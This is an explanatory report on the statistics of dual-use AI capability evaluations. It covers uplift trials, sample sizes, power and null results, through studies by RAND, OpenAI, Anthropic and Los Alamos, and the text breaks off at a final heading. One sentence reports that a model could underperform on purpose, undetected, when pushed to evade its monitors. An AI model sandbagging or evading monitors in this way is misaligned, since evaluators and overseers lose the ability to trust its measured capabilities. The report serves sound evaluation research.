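# Sample size, scenario coverage and method diversity in evaluations of dual-use AI capabilities

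## What dual-use capability evaluations measure, and how sample size limits them

Dual-use capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The capabilities are called dual-use because they also serve legitimate work. A model that troubleshoots laboratory procedures helps vaccine researchers and might help someone making a weapon. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, sometimes with government institutes or outside contractors, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs.

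They concentrate on these domains because one successful attack could do enormous damage. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs how it tests its models, OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also asks whether the danger is new, or whether the same attacker could have done the same thing at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Much dangerous information is already in libraries and on websites, so a model that only repeats it may add little risk. The important measure is therefore uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful uplift should be a core measure of AI safety, and that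 current testing relies too much on methods that don't involve users.

### Thresholds and the decisions that hang on them

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many hardened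 systems without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line between two kinds of attacker. Its first chemical and biological threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The second concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic maintains filters that screen conversations, access controls and security measures against model theft for the first threshold, and extends protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses for the second. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources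 enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

None of these definitions specifies how large an improvement must be to count. OpenAI writes of "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic of models that "significantly help". This vagueness is understandable because there is no settled way to convert success on a test into a probability of attack. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and advise margins of safety for that reason. But researchers can't work out how many people a study needs until someone decides, for example, whether a rise in success from 10% to 15% would matter.

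OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level between full assessments. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it calls for a strong overall argument instead. It concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ widely.

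### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored automatically or against an answer key. Evaluators can use it to compare models cheaply and repeatably, but it does not show whether a person could turn the answers into a working result. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous help in whatever way they think best. They can find problems that no benchmark tests for, but without a comparison group they cannot tell how much the model added. A human uplift study compares people who have AI access with people who do not. It can show that the model changed what they achieved, but only for those people, that task and that version of the model. In tests of autonomous agents, evaluators give the model tools and a goal and let it act alone. These tests can show that the model completes a task without human help, but a model that fails may still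 be useful to a person steering it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes benchmarks, the cheapest of these evaluations, as a source of baseline indications that evaluators can compare across models. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* points to controlled trials for measuring effects on what people can accomplish. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that even benchmarks built around practical laboratory skills miss many real-world complications, so a near-perfect score is hard to translate into a level of danger.

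Near-perfect scores are now common enough to be a problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could complete, and OpenAI was concerned that some of the material had been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and ran expert-led assessments in which the model attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these results together that the model had reached the Critical level.

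Evaluators usually run automated tests first because they cost less. OpenAI runs them on every covered model and reserves red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments for what it calls deep dives. If the automated scores stay below preset thresholds, the advisory group may stop there, so a weakness in the automated tests can prevent the better tests from being run.

All four methods also depend on elicitation, the effort users or testers make to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI tests versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, with the best supporting software it has, and still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

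### People, scenarios and methods

The word "large" is ambiguous when applied to an evaluation, because it could refer to the number of participants or the number of tasks. The number of participants determines how precisely a study measures uplift on the task it set, but has no bearing on tasks the study left out.

An evaluation's coverage depends on the number of scenarios it tests. A scenario is one specified combination of attacker, resources, weapon or target type, and goal. In each scenario, the attacker has to complete a threat chain, the sequence of stages from planning to effect. OpenAI divides the biological chain into five stages and writes test questions for each. A trial with a thousand participants that covers only planning would measure uplift in planning very well but would not measure it in the laboratory stages. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues,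 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had experience of running human uplift studies. One of them said that studies have to restrict the routes open to participants to be feasible, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. Sometimes the gap is a whole domain. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for its combined biological and chemical threshold, which is reasonable only if a model's chemical abilities are no more advanced than its biological ones.

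Using more than one method matters because each kind of test has characteristic errors, and repeating the same kind does not remove them. Ten multiple-choice benchmarks may all fail to measure hands-on skill. A benchmark and a laboratory trial are less likely to have the same errors.

With a fixed budget, testing more scenarios leaves fewer participants for each. A study might have 310 participants and a task that 10% of people complete unaided. With one scenario and 155 people in each group, the study has a good chance of detecting it if AI access doubles the success rate to 20%. If the same participants are split across five scenarios, each group has 31 people, and the study could reliably detect only a rise to about 35% or more within any one scenario. Pooling the results restores precision about the average effect, but the average can hide a large benefit from the model in one scenario.

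### Random assignment, uplift and two kinds of error

Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a difficult task, 100 with an AI model and 100 without. If they chose their own groups, people already keen on technology might join the AI group, and nobody could separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the model. With random assignment, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. The people without AI access are the control group, and the share of them who complete the task is the base success rate.

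If 10% of the control group and 20% of the AI group succeed, the absolute uplift is 10 percentage points and the relative uplift is a doubling. A government can use the absolute figure to work out how many extra successes would result from a given number of attempts. The relative figure makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it can make a small change sound large, such as when a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is described as a tripling.

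Chance alone can produce a gap between groups. A false positive is a finding of uplift where none exists. The significance level, usually 5%, is the rate of false positives researchers accept when there is no effect. A false negative is a failure to detect real uplift. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If AI access raises success from 10% to 20%, a study with 100 people per group has about 64% power, so roughly one in three such studies would miss the effect.

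A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. If one group of 100 has 10 successes and another group of 100 has 20, the interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 20 percentage points. The result is statistically significant, but it is compatible with both almost no uplift and a tripling of the success rate.

These calculations cover only errors due to chance. A study can also go wrong in ways that recruiting more people does not correct. Paskov and colleagues describe several, some of which push the result towards zero. Members of the control group may secretly use AI. Participants who have never worked with a chatbot may get little out of one, although one interviewee noted that the same people might do much better after six months of practice. The baseline is also changing as AI features spread into ordinary software.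 OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021, while a control group with today's internet may already have some AI help.

### How many people a comparison needs

For a comparison of two success rates, a standard approximation gives the number of participants in each group:

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)^2 [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)^2

p1 is the success rate without AI and p2 is the rate with it. The two z values come from the normal distribution and reflect how strictly the researchers want to limit false positives (z_alpha) and false negatives (z_beta). A one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, gives z_alpha = 1.645 at the 5% level, and 80% power gives z_beta = 0.842. The square of their sum is about 6.18. The bracket measures the chance variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the absolute uplift.

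Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 155 people per group, because the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the denominator is 0.01, and 6.18 × 25 is about 155. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket falls to 0.1375, but the denominator falls further, to a quarter of its previous value (0.0025), so the required number rises to about 340 per group. Each row below shows a doubling of the success rate.

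| Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | People per group (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 16 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 points | 44 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 155 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 340 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1,820 |

The required sample size rises steeply as success becomes rarer because detecting a doubling from a low base takes some 15 to 18 successes in the control group and about twice as many in the other, and rarer successes take more participants to collect. The control group should produce about 15 successes in the 10% row, 17 in the 5% row and 18 in the 1% row. For the same absolute increase, a lower base rate requires fewer people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 300 people per group, more than a rise from 10% to 20%. But when success is rare, even a worrying proportional increase is small in absolute terms, which makes it hard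 to detect.

Misuse evaluations tend to fall at that end of the table, because the tasks are hard and many participants are novices. Researchers can score intermediate steps, which more people complete, and some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favour this. Scoring steps makes the study more precise, but researchers must then justify inferring success on the whole task from progress on the steps.

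Stricter standards require more participants. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that AI makes people worse, raises the number needed per group from 155 to about 197, and a one-sided test with 90% power raises it to about 215. If a study tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of at least one false positive when AI has no effect. Testing each outcome at the 1% level corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 250 people per group. The formula also assumes that participants work independently. If they work in teams whose members succeed or fail together, the sample size is the number of teams.

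The formula can also be used in reverse to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that a study of a given size has a stated chance, usually 80%, of detecting. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, on topics ranging from biological risk to software engineering. The studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If a study of 110 people had two groups of 55 and a base success rate of 10%, it could reliably detect a rise to about 28% but would often miss a rise to 20%.

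### Why a null result is not evidence of safety

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference. In a hypothetical trial with 20 people per group, two people succeed without AI and four succeed with it. The difference is not significant, so researchers might report that the model provided no significant uplift. Yet the observed success rate doubled, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 32. If the model truly doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect.

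If two people instead succeed in each group, the measured uplift is zero, but the interval still extends almost 19 points in either direction, so the data remain compatible with AI access nearly tripling the success rate. With 1,000 people per group and 100 successes in each, the interval shrinks to less than three points either way. Neither trial finds a significant difference, but only the larger one gives much reason to think the effect is small. The upper end of the interval is therefore the figure to check. When nobody succeeds, a simple calculation gives an equivalent upper limit. For example, zero successes among ten people is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

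In a release decision, a false negative can do more harm than a false positive. A false positive leads a developer to add safeguards that the model did not need. Safeguards have drawbacks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. A false negative may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate protection, and if the weights are public, nobody can recall it. The usual settings of 5% significance and 80% power allow a 20% chance of missing a real effect, four times the allowed chance of a false positive. That balance makes sense in research where claiming a nonexistent effect is the worse mistake, but it is hard to defend in release decisions. A developer hoping for a null result also has an incentive to run a smaller study, which is more likely to miss a real effect.

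A better approach for this purpose is for researchers to name in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate, and to call the result reassuring only if the upper confidence limit falls below it. If the base success rate is 10% and the model makes no difference, a study needs about 111 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of ten percentage points, using a one-sided 95% limit. It needs about 445 per group to rule out a five-point rise. Even then, the result applies only to the scenario, participants and quality of elicitation in that study.

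Evidence that a model *can* do something is much easier to get. When Astra broke into a hardened browser, OpenAI needed no control group to know that it could, although the company still had to judge whether success against a few such targets extended to "many" hardened systems, as the Critical definition requires. Sample size and coverage matter most for showing that a model cannot do something, and a developer may have to act before it has enough of either. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Although it had not yet established that the model had done so, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released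 the model with strengthened protections.

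## Early studies of attack planning: RAND's 15 teams and OpenAI's 100 participants

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND and OpenAI published, within a week of each other, the first two experiments that compared biological attack planning with and without a chatbot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 2023 classroom exercise gave chatbots to students with no scientific training but had no comparison group doing the same task with only the internet.

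Neither RAND nor OpenAI found a statistically significant uplift, and other writers later cited both results as evidence that language models added little to biological risk. RAND used two models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI used GPT-4, all long obsolete, but both reports contain enough detail to calculate how large an effect each study could have missed.

### RAND's four scenarios

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) used four scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims, location, target population and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional campaign. The 45 participants came from RAND and from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and worked in 15 teams of three.

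Twelve of these teams, the "red cells", made up the main experiment. Each was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Every scenario had three red cells. One had only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model (LLM A or LLM B, which RAND did not name). The other three teams all worked on the third scenario and had AI. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The last had people skilled at getting around a model's refusals, and RAND added it after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful answers.

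Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their differences, and scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan scored 3 on both gets 3.0, while one scored 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

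| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four without it. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

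### Why the team is the unit that counts

Three people who spend seven weeks on one plan produce one score. They share ideas, mistakes and a single AI model, and RAND assigned AI access to whole teams. The main result is therefore based on 12 observations, four of them in the control group. If an analyst counted the 36 red-cell members as separate data points, each with the team's score, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference) would fall from 0.46 points to about 0.25 without any new information.

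With the correct standard error of 0.46, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 1.25 points to a gain of 0.80. A gain of 0.80 would raise the average internet-only plan to 4.32, level with the best of the four. So the data rule out neither a fairly large benefit nor a larger handicap.

With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 points, more than one and a half times the standard deviation of the teams' scores (about 0.9). Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, but that is roughly the smallest *observed* gap that would have reached significance. If AI really had raised scores by 1.0, an experiment of this size would have missed it about half the time.

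They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample, which looks too low. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many teams would reduce their figure of 1.0 to about 0.3. Reaching 0.22 would take about 20 times as many, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would take close to 400 teams.

Much of the trouble came from differences between teams that were unrelated to AI. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. In the third scenario, the five teams with AI scored from 1.25 to 5.24. The two with neither biology nor AI experience came last and third from last among all 15 teams, and the team of AI specialists came first. However, only four experts scored the specialists' plan, and it skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans'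 scores by more than half a point on average. According to the chat logs and interviews, the specialists did well mostly because they read scientific papers carefully. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

Using more uniform teams would therefore also improve precision. Halving the spread in scores has the same effect as quadrupling the number of teams. Mouton and colleagues suggest standardising members' skills and giving every team the same starting information.

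RAND's four scenarios gave broader coverage than a single scenario would have, but each had only one internet-only control team, so nobody could estimate AI's effect within a scenario. Teams with AI averaged 0.81 points better than the control team in the fourth scenario and 0.78 points worse in the first. Either gap could be a real effect of AI or the result of an unusually weak or strong control team.

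### What RAND claimed

As well as comparing scores, Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no output that gave a team critical information it could not have found online. For the models as deployed in 2023, this is better evidence than the p-value. It is weaker evidence about what the models could have done without safeguards, because LLM A refused many detailed questions and several of its teams went back to searching the web. The exercise did not include a model with its safeguards removed, so it offers little guidance on models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

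The report concludes that attack planning was beyond the capabilities of the models of summer 2023. It also says that the lack of statistical significance may be due to the small sample, and that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". No team, with or without AI, wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory. This result supports a modest claim about these teams and models, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

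RAND left out most of the study's caveats when it publicized the results. In its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that the language models available at the time "do not increase the operational risk" of biological attacks by nonstate groups. It mentioned that the technology would evolve, but not that the comparison was based on 12 teams.

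### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 individuals, which avoids the problem of shared scores. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

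Every participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of OpenAI's biological threat chain: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking rubrics. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process so that nobody could assemble the answers into one weapon. The study therefore covered every stage but did not test anyone on a whole attack. Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and the median participant took about three.

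Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time each task took and how difficult participants found it. The accuracy rubric gave no credit for later steps in a category if a participant had missed an earlier one, on the reasoning that the earlier mistake would have stopped the work.

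| Average gain with GPT-4 (10-point scale) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. OpenAI also warned that the gain in completeness might only reflect GPT-4's tendency to write long answers.

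The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. Even if the larger gain among experts was not due to chance, it could have come from their training or from the less restricted model.

### The cost of dividing 100 people

When researchers compare average scores instead of success rates, they usually express the minimum detectable effect in standard deviations. For two groups of n people each, the approximation is:

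minimum detectable effect = (z_alpha + z_beta) × √(2/n)

With 25 people per group, a two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25), or about 0.8 standard deviations. It has about a 41% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which many researchers would call medium-sized.

If OpenAI had treated all 100 people as one sample, with 50 per group, the smallest detectable effect would have been 0.56. In general, splitting a sample into k equal subgroups multiplies the smallest detectable effect in each by the square root of k. Researchers need k times as many people to recover the lost precision.

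Correcting for multiple comparisons further increases the minimum detectable effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing accuracy alone requires ten comparisons (five tasks in two cohorts), and testing all five measures requires 50. The table shows the minimum detectable effect for two-sided tests and for the one-sided tests that OpenAI ran.

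| Comparison | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| All participants together, 50 per group | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| One cohort, 25 per group | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| One cohort, corrected for 10 comparisons | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| One cohort, corrected for 50 comparisons | 1.17 | 1.11 |

Showing that one subgroup benefited more than another is harder still, because the difference combines the chance errors of both estimates. The experts' and students' gains would have had to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations to be detectable, even with no correction. That is twice the detectable effect for the whole sample, and reducing it to 0.56 would take four times as many participants.

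OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It stopped at 100 people partly because of cost and partly because each new participant learns something about creating biological threats, and OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the test without training many people in the subject.

### The dispute over the correction

The argument centred on a footnote in OpenAI's report. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses in search of a significant result. He said OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and the correction obscured the answer.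 He also objected that 25 people per group was very few, and that a failure to reach significance proves nothing about safety.

Marcus is right about the main question. A correction is appropriate before claiming that GPT-4 helped with one particular task, but it is needlessly strict for a test of overall accuracy. OpenAI partly agreed, noting that a false negative in this field may do far more harm than a false positive. Still, the result in the footnote is not a confirmed finding, because analysts can always find a more favourable test once they have seen the data. Marcus called for a larger group of experts and a single test registered in advance.

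He overstated some of his other arguments. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. But the five results are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If slightly more able people happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would tend to do better on every task. Treating members of the same RAND team as independent data points would be a similar mistake.

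Marcus also pointed out that on the formulation task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it, and he called this a fourfold improvement. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The comparison is also one of several he could have picked.

The footnote does help bound the uncertainty. If it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 and a one-sided 5% test, the standard error was at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% confidence interval at its widest ran from about −0.2 to +1.9. If the students' scores varied as much, the interval for their gain of 0.25 would have run from about −0.8 to +1.3.

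OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". The best estimate was mild, but "at most" refers to the upper limit, which was nearly two points on a ten-point scale and may not be mild. Nobody knows whether it is, since OpenAI also said that it had no established way to decide how large a gain would be dangerous. Elsewhere in the report, it interpreted the results less reassuringly, as a sign that the research version may increase experts' access to information about biological threats.

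### How others used the results

Headlines favoured the reassuring reading. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) still reported an increase, but *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item, described an inconclusive gain as "negligible additional risk".

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI whether they could find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He added that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. OpenAI's difference was positive, but in RAND's study a larger sample with the same gap would have shown that the models made plans slightly worse.

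By the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues had cited both null results to argue that language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with internet access. They noted that the studies were small and their methods immature. Their summary table gives RAND's sample size as 45 and OpenAI's as 100, and the text describes the second as more than twice the first. But RAND's main comparison had 12 independent results, while OpenAI's had 100.

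The two null results also support each other less than they seem to, because the studies had much in common. Both relied on experts marking written answers, and Peppin and colleagues observe that Gryphon Scientific took part in both. It supplied 18 of RAND's participants and two of RAND's eight judges, and it provided the tasks and graders for OpenAI's study.

Later accounts of these studies contain errors. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, write that RAND tested GPT-4, although RAND did not name the models it tested. They also group OpenAI's study with evaluations that had no control group or randomisation, but the table in their appendix correctly lists it as a randomised trial.

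### What has replaced them

Neither result is strong evidence about current models. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's High threshold for biology. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, a very different message from that of RAND's 2024 study.

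Other trials have been larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory work instead of written plans. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 participants across four weapon domains.

Small planning studies still appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people planned with a new model, Beam, and ten with an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developers acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain with only 20 participants, but concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. However, both groups used AI, so the trial had no control group without AI for measuring uplift.

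## Trials with ten or fewer people per group, and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and put only Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It based this decision partly on a planning trial with eight to ten people in each group, less than half as many as in the subgroups of OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic reported the trial in the models' joint system card, a document that describes the tests and safeguards behind a release.

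### A two-day planning trial

Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

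| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The ratio of 2.53 compares marks for written plans, not the likelihood of obtaining a weapon with and without Opus 4. Every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical error. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer such errors than the control group's. The trial covered planning for one type of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations itself at the time and relied on British and American government institutes for them.

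Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significant risk. Epoch AI objected that readers could not tell where these limits came from, and that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. The 0.8 limit is also unclear. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' average scores, the group using the model would have to average 105% to reach it. If it means that group's average score, the group would reach it at 3.2 times the control average.

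The 2.8-fold limit is easier to interpret because it corresponds to an average score of 70%. People using Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is below the limit, but Anthropic considered this too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It concluded that Sonnet 4 had not crossed it.

### What a group of ten can establish

Anthropic does not define the ± figures in the card's text. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval is 25 to 51 percentage points for Opus 4's advantage and about 1.8 to 4.1 for the uplift ratio. If they are 95% limits on the averages, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to more than 5. In either case, the trial shows that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but not whether the uplift was above or below 2.8. The advantage itself would be in doubt only if the figures are standard errors.

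Sonnet 4's result is also less certain than it looks. The interval for its ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.7, just under the limit, on the first reading and from 1.0 to 3.6 on the second. Anthropic noted that its Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, probably less capable than the released one.

Ratios are unstable when the control group is small, because any error in its average affects every comparison. If one of ten people in the control group had scored 25 points lower, the group's average would have fallen to 22.5% and Opus 4's uplift would have risen to 2.8.

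Results also depend on how the plans are scored. A forum summary, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, gives an uplift of about 2.1 for the previous model. Anthropic later put it at 1.53 using Deloitte's updated rubric. If both figures describe the same plans, the new rubric lowered the ratio by about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit.

Small samples are much less informative when the outcome is only success or failure. Suppose 5 of 10 people succeed with AI and 2 of 10 succeed without it. The ratio is 2.5, almost the same as Opus 4's. A one-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is the probability that chance alone would put at least five of the seven successes in the AI group. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.6 to 10, so the data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate to AI raising it tenfold.

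If two people in the control group succeeded, the AI group would need seven successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true success rates were 20% and 50%, a trial of this size would produce a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. With five people per group, three successes against none gives a p-value of 0.083, and four against none gives 0.024.

Anthropic could detect a difference with so few people because a graded mark carries more information than a pass or fail. But it then had to judge what a plan that scored 63% meant for an attack. The company wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

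Anthropic presents its result as an update to RAND's null result and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of the change, but Anthropic had also removed its models' safeguards, which RAND had not done.

### Two laboratory pilots

Planning trials leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn at the bench. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biological procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift.

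If each group had four people, only four successes against none would have been statistically significant. That result was impossible because the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic said the pilot was not strong evidence about uplift either way. It tentatively concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts had suggested. The procedures were fairly basic, so the pilot provides little evidence about harder ones. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

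Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published a pilot study with a similar problem in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use it with ChatGPT o1, a 2024 reasoning model that OpenAI gave them access to. Each person had two attempts at a three-day procedure to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, and the researchers then tested the samples for the protein.

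| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

A reader could describe the results from the same ten people as a tripling of success or a difference of one person. If ChatGPT raised first-attempt success from 20% to 60%, a trial with five people per group would find a statistically significant difference about one time in seven. Specialists also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the control group's success is not a reliable measure of what novices can do alone.

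### The case for studying mechanisms

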